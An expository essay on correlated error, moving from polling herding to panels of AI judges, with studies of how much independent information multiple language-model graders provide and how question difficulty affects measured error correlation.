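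The original estimates may be too high. In *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*, Tierney and Volfovsky (2023) argue that the 2018 model allows opinion to change only in a straight line before the election, so it counts other changes in opinion as polling error. With a more flexible model, they found that shared errors were 10% smaller in presidential races and 25% smaller in Senate races, and that earlier models had overstated the extra scatter two- to threefold. But these corrections hardly change the value of averaging. If the shared error is a quarter smaller and the extra scatter a third of its former size, twenty polls of 800 people are worth about 2.0 independent polls instead of 1.9.

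A routine choice that nobody thinks of as risky can cause shared error. Many firms, for example, divide undecided voters evenly or in proportion to everyone else's preferences. Bon, Ballard and Baffour (2019), in *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations*, extended the 2018 model to 1,905 polls in 129 state races and attributed a sizeable part of the increased bias in 2016 to undecided voters. Undecided voters made up 5.1% of respondents in the last week of that campaign, compared with 2.7% in 2004.

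It can also come from a very slight tendency for one side's supporters to avoid pollsters. Mark the Ballot's *Reflections on polling aggregation* (2020) describes the statistician Xiao-Li Meng's analysis of the 2016 American polls, which together covered about 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters. Meng assumed a correlation of 0.005 between responding and voting intention. The effective sample size is the ratio of people polled to people not polled, divided by the square of that correlation, which gives (1/99) / 0.000025, or about 404. The combined polls were therefore about as informative as a random sample of 400 people.

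### Why a pollster might hide an unusual result

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) explains why a manager who cares about reputation might ignore good private information and copy someone else. In the model, skilled managers receive useful signals and the rest receive noise, but nobody knows which managers are skilled. The crucial assumption is that skilled managers see the same evidence, so they tend to be right or wrong together. A manager's reputation therefore suffers less from a mistake that others also made.

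The argument also applies to two pollsters who each predict a winner. Suppose each has a 50% chance of being skilled. Skilled pollsters are right 80% of the time and always agree with each other, while unskilled ones guess. The table shows how likely clients would think it is, after the election, that the second pollster is skilled, if they took both predictions at face value.

| Second pollster | First pollster was right | First pollster was wrong |
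|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the first | 65% | 46% |
| Disagreed | 13% | 53% |

A second pollster who disagrees with the first gains seven points of reputation if the first was wrong and loses 52 if the first was right. Disagreeing is therefore worthwhile only if the second pollster is at least 88% sure that the first is wrong. A pollster whose data contradict the first prediction can't be that sure, because either of them might be the unskilled one. If skilled pollsters made unrelated errors, this incentive to agree would disappear, because clients would rate the second pollster at 62% for a correct prediction and 29% for a wrong one, whatever the first had said.

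A pollster can also withhold the poll. If clients never learn of it, the pollster keeps the original 50%, which is better than the 33% that disagreeing yields on average when the two predictions are equally likely to be right.

### Survation and Selzer

On 6 May 2015, the eve of the general election, the British firm Survation interviewed 1,045 people by telephone and found the Conservatives ahead of Labour by 37% to 31%, almost exactly the eventual result. Its chief executive, Damian Lyons Lowe, wrote after the election that the figures looked so out of line with other polls, including the firm's own, that he had "chickened out" of publishing them. Survation's published online poll had the two parties tied at 31%. Withholding a poll because it differs from others is herding in the strict sense, and nobody could have detected it by comparing published polls.

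Lyons Lowe's doubts were reasonable at the time. A poll of that size has a standard error of about 2.5 points on the lead, so if the race had been tied, a gap of six points or more would have appeared only about 2% of the time. The poll's accuracy was also partly luck, since even an unbiased poll of 1,045 people would come within a point of the true lead less than a third of the time.

Ann Selzer published a final Iowa poll in 2024 that wrongly had Harris ahead. The poll, based on interviews with 808 likely voters for the *Des Moines Register*, missed the margin by 16 points, nearly five times its standard error. Random sampling error could not plausibly explain a miss that large. Selzer had good reason to trust her methods, because her final polls in 2016 and 2020 had both shown Trump seven points ahead when most others showed a closer race, and he won by nine and eight. After the 2024 miss,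 Trump sued her and the newspaper.

Nobody could have told from the numbers alone which outlier was right. But even when readers would be wise to doubt an outlier, withholding it hides how much the polls disagree. If Survation had released its telephone poll, the average Conservative lead in the final British polls would have risen only from 0.1 points to 0.6. The standard deviation of the leads would have roughly doubled, from 0.9 points to 1.9, and readers would have had less reason to think the pollsters were sure of a tie.

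## Nine AI judges worth about two votes

Researchers can measure how correlated AI judges' errors are by running the same judges on thousands of questions with reference answers. Pollsters have to wait for an election to measure their shared error, and each election gives them only one result. Each AI judge grades without seeing the others' grades, which rules out herding, so any mistakes the judges share must come from the models, the prompt or the questions.

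### The hope behind panels

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing one large AI judge with a panel of smaller ones. Most evaluations then used OpenAI's GPT-4, which was expensive and tended to favour answers from GPT models. The researchers, who worked at the AI company Cohere, combined its Command R model with Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They expected models from different companies to have different biases, which a vote would partly cancel.

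On three question-answering datasets, each panel member judged whether an answer matched the reference answer, and the majority vote became the panel's verdict. The researchers measured agreement with human graders using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The panel scored 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867, while GPT-4 scored 0.627, 0.841 and 0.830 and cost at least seven times as much.

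Voting contributed little to that gain. The best small model on each dataset scored 0.749, 0.902 and 0.873 on its own, and the panel narrowly beat its best member twice and narrowly lost once. GPT-4's lowest score also rose from 0.627 to 0.725 when the researchers told it not to overthink. The panel still protected against choosing a weaker judge, since nobody could have known in advance that Haiku would be the best member on two datasets and Command R on the third.

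### Kohli's nine judges

In May 2026, Kohli measured how much independent information a larger panel of nine judges contains. The judges came from seven developers: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

Three of the four tasks test language inference. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge reads two observations and picks the more likely explanation of what happened in between. For each of these items, 100 people had already given answers, and Kohli used the most common one as the reference answer. Kohli took 1,000 items from each dataset, split equally among items on which people had disagreed a little, moderately and a lot. The fourth task uses 1,000 items from RewardBench and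 is the only one that involves grading AI output. In it, the judge picks the better of two responses.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

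The effective number of votes comes from Kish's formula, which treats all pairs of judges as about equally correlated. A second method without that assumption gave 2.16 on MNLI, compared with 2.18 from Kish's formula.

For the last row, Kohli recorded how often each judge confused one label with another, separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement. Kohli then simulated a panel by drawing each judge's vote independently from those rates. The real panel fell short of the simulated one by 22.0 points on MNLI, 14.0 on SNLI, 7.6 on AlphaNLI and 6.8 on RewardBench. Three levels are a coarse measure of difficulty, and researchers dispute how much of the correlation a finer measure would explain.

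The panel roughly tied with its best member on MNLI and did worse than it on the other three tasks. This comparison is demanding because Kohli used the reference answers to the same items to identify the best judge. The average judge was right on 67.5% of the MNLI items, so voting still gained 4.5 points over a judge picked at random.

Other researchers have found that majorities rarely beat the best member. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested panels of three models that answered questions rather than judging answers. On three benchmarks, the majority beat the strongest member in about 10%, 5% and 0.6% of the panels. In *STRIVE* (2026), the six better judge configurations had a mean error correlation of 0.49, and their majority did nine points worse than the best of them. The test had only 30 items, so that gap is about three items.

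Kohli's panel was also less reliable when unanimous than independent judges would be. On MNLI, all nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. Nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one item. On 29 of the 51, the judges chose the same wrong label, so 29 of the 319 unanimous verdicts (9.1%) were wrong. Kohli puts the share of wrong unanimous verdicts for independent judges at about 0.02%.

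Some of those mistakes are debatable. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had given the panel's answer. But in about half of the mistakes, the judges marked a contradiction where most people did not, which suggests a shared bias rather than independent errors on ambiguous sentences.

### What failed to help

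Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. The two OpenAI models had an error correlation of 0.437 and the two Meta models 0.435, against an average of 0.389 for pairs from different families. Two pairs are too few to measure a family effect well, but the three strongest correlations all crossed company lines:

- Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro: 0.603
- GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5: 0.588
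- Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3: 0.564

When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93, compared with 2.09 for the average panel of seven. The most accurate judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Removing a single judge raised accuracy on MNLI in six of the nine cases, by as much as 1.3 points when Gemini 2.5 Pro was removed.

New prompts did not help either. Rewording the question, reversing the order of the labels and making the models' answers more random all left the effective number on MNLI between 2.15 and 2.17. Asking the judges to write out their reasoning lowered it to 1.94 and reduced the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

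Kohli then tried three ways of weighting the votes. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's typical mistakes from the votes alone. Accuracy weighting gives more weight to more accurate judges. Correlation weighting, adapted from a method for choosing investments, gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap with those of other judges. Accuracy and correlation weighting both need reference answers, so Kohli set the weights on one part of the data and tested them on another.

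| Accuracy (%) | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Accuracy weighting | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Correlation weighting | 72.4 | 78.4 | 86.2 | 94.1 |

Dawid–Skene closed about 11% of the gap to the prediction for independent judges on AlphaNLI, and correlation weighting closed 21% on RewardBench, but each made the panel worse on another task. Kohli concluded that the judges' correlated errors cause the problem, rather than the method of combining votes.

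The accuracy-weighting test adds little support for that conclusion, because weighting could hardly have changed the panel's verdicts. The judges' accuracies on MNLI ranged only from 64.4% to 71.8%. If weights are proportional to accuracy, the four best judges have less combined weight than the five worst, so weighting can only break ties, and just 11 MNLI items were tied. Nine judges cannot tie when there are two options, as on AlphaNLI and RewardBench, and weighting changed nothing on either.

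### Why nine is the wrong comparison

Even nine independent people would count as fewer than nine votes on this measure. Kohli drew ten labels at random for each item from the 100 human answers and calculated their effective number in the same way, getting 5.8 on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. Because the labels were drawn at random, these numbers fall below ten only because of shared difficulty, meaning that some items divide people more than others.

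The same formula converts these figures from ten human labels to nine, for a direct comparison with the AI judges.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine human labels | 5.5 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Nine AI judges | 2.2 | 2.35 | 2.5 |
| AI as a share of human | 40% | 51% | 64% |

The AI panel was therefore worth roughly half as much as a human panel of the same size, rather than the quarter the headline might suggest. Ambiguous items do not account for all of the deficit. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. The effective number was lowest on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers.

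The human labels came from a large, mixed crowd. People who share a profession may be much more correlated, as Dooskin (2026) found in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, a report from Squoosh, which sells AI predictions of web-page tests. In such a test, a business shows two versions of a page to different visitors to see which one leads to more sales or sign-ups. Fifteen human experts predicted the winners. They agreed moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.53), but their predictions matched the real outcomes no better than chance, and together they were worth about 1.8 independent experts.

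Squoosh's judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash polled 16 times, was worth about two votes. On 33 new tests where its votes were unanimous, it picked the winner 76% of the time, while always choosing the changed page would have been right 94% of the time. The judge had made the same unanimous calls on all 31 tests shared with an earlier run, so its answers were repeatable even though they were less accurate than that simple rule. The sample is small and the company was evaluating its own product, but it had no obvious reason to publish such an unflattering result unless it was true.

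### Asking one model several times

One easy way to build a panel is to ask a single model the same question repeatedly, with settings that let its answers vary. In July 2026, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang) audited such juries on tasks where the judge chooses the better of two responses. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately misleading comparisons, the errors in repeated votes from one Qwen3 model had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97. For models from the Chinese company MiniMax, the correlation was 0.66 to 0.71. Five votes from the Qwen3 model are therefore worth at most 1.05 independent votes, and five from a MiniMax model are worth about 1.3 or 1.4.

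The measured correlation also helped predict the juries' accuracy. When Yang and colleagues treated the votes as independent, their predictions of each jury's accuracy had a median error of 7.8 points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM, a second dataset. Accounting for the correlation reduced these errors to 0.8 and 0.4 points. This supports using error correlation to estimate a panel's value, at least when all the votes come from one model.

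Juries of different models also did worse than independent judges would have. All the models had the same prompt, so the audit cannot separate the effect of a shared prompt from that of similar training. In Kohli's experiment, however, changing the prompt for all nine judges hardly affected the correlation.

### Newer models

Kohli's judges date from 2024 and 2025. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, September 2026) used the same three language-inference datasets to test 32 models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The 32 judges were worth fewer votes than Kohli's nine on every dataset, although more capable models might be expected to share fewer mistakes. On Kohli's measure, they were worth 1.97 votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI.

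These figures imply mean error correlations of about 0.49, 0.43 and 0.48, all higher than in the older panel. The new panel includes up to five models from one company, which may have raised the correlation a little. But Li and colleagues found almost the same variety of errors in random panels of nine as in panels with at most one model per company. The majority vote of the 32 judges beat the best single judge only on SNLI, by about one point.

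The newer judges matched people on MNLI no better than Kohli's nine, averaging 66.0% compared with 67.5%, although the two studies may not have used the same items. The models had improved greatly in other ways, so many of these errors may come from a lasting difference between how models and most people read the sentences, rather than a lack of ability.

Li and colleagues also questioned whether counting answers as right or wrong is the best way to value a panel. If people split 60–30–10 over three labels, the second label is a more common human answer than the third, but choosing either counts as the same error. The researchers therefore compared the share of judges choosing each label with the share of people choosing it. By this standard, the 32 judges came as close to the full human distribution as 2.3 randomly chosen human labels on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. If new judges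 resembled the existing ones, adding an unlimited number of them would raise these values only to about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

A third measure, of how varied the judges' errors are, gave 4.2 to 6.5. Errors can vary without cancelling out, so this larger number does not mean the panel's average is more accurate. The figure of about two votes therefore applies to right-or-wrong scoring. Other purposes give somewhat different numbers, all far below 32.

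Grading against a rubric, a list of criteria an answer should meet, is closer to everyday use of AI judges than labelling sentences is. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on essays, chatbot replies and exam answers that people had already graded. They compared these judges with Jev, a classifier that gives a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. Jev might have made different mistakes because its design is so different.

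On criteria with graded scales, when the classifier Jev made the errors it was most confident about, the language models repeated its wrong verdict 96% of the time. To estimate how often unrelated errors would match, the researchers checked other answers with the same criterion and the same human grade, and found that each language model gave that same wrong verdict about 50% of the time. With a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%. More expensive models and longer reasoning changed the results little, and the typical jury never did significantly better than the most accurate judge.

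Some of the repeated "errors" may again be differences of opinion. Among answers that several people had graded, the graders disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. The judges also agreed with each other more than with the human grades on all seven test sets that used graded scales. The judges may have shared a bias, or the people may have followed grading conventions that the judges weren't given.

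### When a correlated panel is still right

Fixed answer options make it easy for judges to make identical mistakes, because there are few possible wrong answers. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, studied small panels of models that each solved problems themselves instead of grading solutions. All the models gave the same wrong answer on 14.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test with ten options per question. This never happened on the 60 problems from two years of the AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. Other factors also matter, since the rate was slightly higher on a set of olympiad problems (4.0%) than on multiple-choice science questions (3.0%). Agreement between models that solve a problem separately can still be much better evidence than agreement between judges choosing from two or three labels.

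Judges can also share gaps in their knowledge. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, gave three small models factual claims in which the researchers had changed a number or a name. All three models together accepted an altered number about 3 times as often as independence predicts, and an altered name about 18 times as often. The error correlations were similar, at 0.40 and 0.37, but the multiples can still differ this much because, for a given correlation, they grow as individual errors become rarer. When the researchers supplied a trustworthy reference text with each claim, the models made no unanimous mistakes. This is a best case, because in practice someone has to find the right text first.

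In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) at Amazon asked a panel of AI judges whether a product description supported a stated fact, such as the colour of a laptop stand, so the judges always had the relevant text. Seven models with three prompts each made 21 judges, but their errors had a mean correlation of 0.36, which made them worth about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still did better than every individual judge and matched the final labels on 95% of 12,726 products. That percentage somewhat overstates the panel's accuracy, because the researchers accepted most labels without human review when the panel agreed with the label their software had originally assigned.

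A human check of 400 such cases is better evidence. The reviewer overturned 12 of the 300 split verdicts and none of the 100 unanimous ones. With so small a sample, the true error rate for unanimous verdicts could be as high as 3%, and the sample included only cases where the original label matched the panel's. Even so, Amazon's judges were almost as correlated as Kohli's, and Kohli's judges were wrong in 9.1% of their unanimous verdicts on MNLI. A panel whose members seldom err can be reliable even if it is worth only two or three votes.

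## Do hundreds of models err alike, or are some questions just hard?

Kohli's nine judges tended to fail on the same items. Either the models share faults, or some items would defeat almost any judge. Public leaderboards offer much more evidence because they record how hundreds of models answered the same thousands of questions. Two teams compared these answers in 2025 and concluded that models make similar mistakes, especially the better models. In 2026 a third team returned to the same leaderboards, adjusted for the difficulty of each question, and found that much of the similarity disappeared.

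### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two leaderboards of multiple-choice exam questions. One, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford University's Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions.

Two good models agree on most questions because both are right. The researchers therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they picked the same wrong option. Helm's questions have three wrong options each, so models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. The average pair matched 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random choice. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of those on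 Helm matched more often than they would have by choosing at random.

A few pairs of models made almost identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 both failed on about 22% of Helm's questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. Hard questions cannot explain such a close match, since the average pair faced the same questions and matched only 60% of the time.

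A regression on all the pairs found other factors associated with matching errors. The table gives the change in the match rate for each factor, in percentage points, holding the others constant.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

On Helm, accuracy mattered about six times as much as having the same developer. If that holds for judges, picking strong models from different companies, as is usually advised, will not make their errors much more independent.

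Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. If one wrong option on each Helm question attracted three-quarters of the errors and the other two split the rest equally, two models that erred independently would pick the same wrong option 59% of the time when both were wrong, almost exactly the observed rate. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) gives an idea of how much the appeal of wrong options varies. All 37 models in that study failed on 160 of the roughly 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro. If they had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, the most popular one would have attracted about 23% of the models. Across the 160 questions, the actual share was spread evenly between 23% and 100%.

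When 37 models all choose the same "wrong" answer, the answer key may be at fault. Faulty keys would also make accurate models look more alike. Suppose that 3% of the answers in a four-option key are wrong, and that models otherwise err independently and at random. Two models that know 60% of the answers would then choose the same answer on about 36% of the questions where both are marked wrong. For two models that know 90%, the figure would be about 73%, because both answered most of those questions correctly. The 3% is an assumption, but the example shows that the link between accuracy and matching errors need not come from any fault in the models. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that their measure treats all wrong answers alike and ignores differences in difficulty.

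### When a model's own answers serve as the key

Kim and colleagues then used the leaderboards to simulate AI judging. The most accurate model from each company or family served as the judge, and its answers became the reference answers, so another model's answer counted as correct whenever it matched the judge's. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, often most for those from its own company or family, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

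For example, suppose the judge is right on 80% of the questions and a weaker model is right on 60%, all of which the judge also gets right. Both are wrong on 20% of the questions. If they choose the same wrong option on 60% of those, as the average Helm pair does, the weaker model gets 12 undeserved points and scores 72%. Suppose a stronger model is right on 90%, including every question the judge gets right. It gets 80 points for the questions both get right and 6 more for matching the judge's wrong answers on the 10% both get wrong, so it scores 86%. The true gap between the two models is 30 points, but the gap in the judge's scores is 14.

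The models in this example share no particular weakness. As questions get harder, weaker models fail before stronger ones, and the scores are still distorted. Users of such a judge therefore need to check it against real reference answers, whichever explanation of the overlap is right.

### Applicants that every model rejects

The third dataset came from hiring. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés suited 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations themselves. They defined a model's error as its rating minus the human one. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors correlated at about 0.65.

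That number is probably too high, because the researchers subtracted the same human rating from both models' ratings, so any quirk in the human rating appears in both errors. If the human ratings contained as much random variation as each model's, the errors would have a correlation of 0.5 even if the models had nothing in common.

Kim and colleagues also simulated firms that each interview the quarter of applicants their model ranks highest. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the difference may not all be unfair.

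Gorecki and Hardt (2025) came to a milder conclusion in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*. They tested 50 models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt, and found that the models were similar but few people were rejected by all of them. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the outcome depends on how selective each decision is. If identical firms each interview a quarter of the applicants, three-quarters are rejected by every firm, but if they each interview three-quarters, only a quarter are.

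In another of Kim and colleagues' simulations, where each firm could hire only one person, firms found the best applicants when they used the latest models. Those models were more correlated with each other than a random selection of models, but they were also more accurate, and the accuracy outweighed the correlation. Anyone considering adding a weaker judge to a panel for variety faces the same trade-off.

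### Judges that favour similar models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure of similarity that counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones. They called it CAPA, for "chance adjusted probabilistic agreement". It compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

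CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A model usually gives each option a probability. For each question, the researchers multiplied the two models' probabilities for each option and added up the products. The observed agreement is the average of these sums over all questions. Let p and q be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and let n be the number of options. Independent models would agree on the correct option with probability pq. If they spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options, they would agree on a wrong one with probability (1 − p)(1 − q)/(n − 1). The expected agreement is the sum of these two probabilities.

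With four options and p = q = 0.7, the expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. If the models agree 68% of the time, CAPA is 0.16/0.48, or 0.33. A value of 0 means they agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree.

Goel and colleagues asked nine AI judges to mark free-form answers from 39 models to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions. The judges had no reference answers and relied on their own knowledge. The models also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, which gave their true accuracy and their similarity to each judge. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. But the Llama model was more accurate in multiple-choice form, at 51% against 41%.

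On average, a judge's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the models' similarity to that judge. Much of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges and deserve high scores. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Similarity thus accounted for 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy left unexplained.

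Question difficulty explains this result less convincingly than it explains Kim and colleagues' match rates, because all the models answered the same questions. It could still play some part, since a model that fails mainly on questions most models get wrong will resemble every judge more than an equally accurate model whose errors are scattered. Goel and colleagues also noted that they had not established causation. That would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse, and nobody yet knew how to do that.

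They then divided 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy. Within each group, they compared each model only with models from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro and a set of reasoning tasks called BIG-Bench Hard.

The rise was steeper among models that had gone through instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. The untuned versions of Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B had a CAPA of 0.04, while the tuned versions had 0.17. This may be because developers tune their models on similar instructions. The researchers doubted that a different architecture would help much, but their figures are a little more encouraging. A tuned Falcon model built on Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer architecture, had a CAPA of only 0.07 with the same tuned Llama model, though a single model is weak evidence.

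### Independent judges that look alike

CAPA adjusts for accuracy but not for item difficulty, and difficulty alone can make it large. Suppose nine judges grade answers as right or wrong. Half the items are easy and half are hard, and each judge errs on 10% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. On any given item, the judges err independently.

Each judge is wrong on 35% of all items. Two judges are both wrong on 1% of the easy items (0.1 × 0.1) and 36% of the hard ones (0.6 × 0.6), which averages 18.5%. If errors fell at random across the whole test, both would be wrong on 12.25% of items (0.35 × 0.35). The difference, 0.0625, is the covariance of their errors. Dividing it by the variance of each judge's errors, 0.2275 (0.35 × 0.65), gives an error correlation of 0.27, and CAPA is also 0.27.

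At that correlation, nine judges are equivalent to 2.8 independent ones. Their majority vote is right on 99.9% of the easy items but only 27% of the hard ones. Overall, it is right 63% of the time, slightly less often than any single judge (65%).

To check whether difficulty explained the similarity, Goel and colleagues sorted the questions by the share of models that answered correctly. They found about the same similarity at every level, with a slight increase for the hardest questions. In the example above, CAPA would drop to zero if it were calculated separately for the easy and hard items. The check is therefore evidence that difficulty doesn't fully explain the similarity, provided the researchers recalculated the expected agreement at each level. It isn't conclusive, because models can still agree on equally hard questions if each question has one very tempting wrong option. The check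 also didn't test whether similarity still rose with accuracy among equally hard questions.

### Adding difficulty to the baseline

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, put difficulty into the independence baseline itself. One of them, Nikhil Garg, had also worked on Kim and colleagues' study. They used item response theory, which specialists in educational testing developed to separate how able a student is from how hard an exam question is. In its simplest form, the probability that model j answers question i correctly is

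P = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + bᵢ).

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, and bᵢ is higher for easier questions. The discrimination aᵢ measures how much ability matters on question i. The function Φ turns any number into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(−1) is 16%.

The nine judges in the example fit this formula if each judge has an ability of 0, each item has a discrimination of 1, and b is 1.28 for easy items and −0.25 for hard ones. Each judge then has a 90% chance of being right on easy items and a 40% chance on hard ones. A better judge, with an ability of 1, would be right on 99% of easy items and 77% of hard ones.

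The researchers estimated the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties from the table of right and wrong answers. They then subtracted each predicted probability from the actual result, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If two models' differences still rise and fall together across the questions, the models have more in common than ability and difficulty can explain. This remaining correlation is called the excess correlation, and it is zero in the example.

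Jo and colleagues calculated the excess for 72 models on Helm and 451 on Hugging Face, using four baselines. Three ignored question difficulty: Kim and colleagues' baseline, a version of Goel and colleagues' that used only the chosen answers, and a formula that included only model ability. All three gave strong positive correlations. The fourth added question difficulty, which shrank the correlations substantially and turned some from strongly positive to slightly negative.

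The main analysis gave each answer option on each question its own difficulty. A wrong option that nearly all the models choose therefore counts as a hard item, even if they choose it because they all learned the same misconception. A second analysis scored only whether each answer was right and gave similar results. Goel and colleagues' check may have come out differently because difficulty could explain why models fail on the same questions, while tempting options explain why they choose the same wrong answer.

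Part of the reversal comes from the fitting, which sets each question's difficulty so that the predicted number of correct answers roughly matches the actual number. This makes the leftovers for each question sum to roughly zero, so if one model does better than predicted, others must do worse. With m models of similar accuracy, an exact balance would force the average correlation between leftovers to −1/(m − 1), whatever the models are like. That is −0.014 for 72 models and −0.125 for nine judges. An average close to zero is therefore weak evidence that models are independent, and this method can show only that some pairs are more alike than others.

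Some pairs of models on Hugging Face remained more similar than expected even after the researchers accounted for question difficulty. The ranking of pairs from most to least similar also stayed fairly stable whichever baseline they used. When they allowed each model two kinds of ability instead of one, the Hugging Face models formed clusters. These mostly followed the models' origins, such as a common contributor or development process, rather than strengths in particular subjects, such as mathematics or reading. On Helm, one kind of ability, closely related to overall accuracy, captured nearly all the differences between models.

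### How a uniform group hides its uniformity

Estimating difficulty from the models' own failures can hide correlated errors when the models are too similar. Ten exact copies of one model would all get a given question right or all get it wrong, so the fitted formula would rate every question as either extremely easy or extremely hard. It would then predict every answer perfectly, leaving no unexplained errors that could show a correlation, and the copies would appear to be independent.

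Jo and colleagues found the same effect in real data. When they analysed only OpenAI's models on Helm, the excess correlation among them was no more than noise, although these models probably have similar designs and training data. The correlation among OpenAI's models appeared as they added models from other companies. The added models succeeded on some questions that OpenAI's models failed, which showed that those questions were not hard for every model.

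They repeated the exercise with simpler programs that predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. A set of random forests, which average many decision trees, looked unrelated when analysed alone. Their excess correlation rose when the researchers added two other kinds of program, and rose again when they added 25 artificial models whose chance of being right was the same for every person, although the random forests themselves had not changed. An analyst can thus make a group look more or less alike by choosing what to compare it with, since a narrow selection can hide the excess and unrealistic models can exaggerate it.

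The choice of baseline gives even more freedom. Jo and colleagues proved that for any pattern of agreement among models, however strong, some baseline explains it completely. For example, nine judges can produce only 512 (2⁹) patterns of right and wrong verdicts on an item. A baseline can have 512 types of item, one for each pattern, with the type determining every judge's verdict. If each type is as common as its pattern is in the data, the baseline reproduces the data exactly. Once the type is known, one judge's verdict provides no further information about another's, so even perfect copies count as independent under this baseline.

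No sensible analyst would use that baseline, but more ordinary baselines can approach it as they include more kinds of ability. When Jo and colleagues increased the number of kinds from one to 64, the leftover correlations shrank towards zero. Two or three kinds might represent skills such as mathematics and reading. But with only 72 models on Helm, 64 kinds come close to giving every model its own category, so the drop in correlation at that point means very little. Jo and colleagues recommended that researchers justify their baseline and their selection of models and questions. They also showed that estimates of difficulty are more stable when the models and questions are more varied.

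### Equal correlations, different remedies

Errors that are correlated because some questions are hard are still correlated. The nine judges in the example have no excess correlation once the baseline includes difficulty, but their majority is still right only 63% of the time. The ordinary error correlation is therefore the right measure for judging how useful a panel is. The excess correlation helps in deciding how to improve the panel.

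Nine other judges could also be right 65% of the time. On a random 27% of items, all nine would respond to the same cue, such as the length of the answer, and give the same verdict, which would be right 65% of the time. They would decide the remaining items independently. Their error correlation would also be 0.27.

| | Shared difficulty | Shared cue |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation | 0.27 | 0.27 |
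| Effective number of judges | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Majority right | 63% | 78% |
| Share of verdicts that are unanimous | 20% | 29% |
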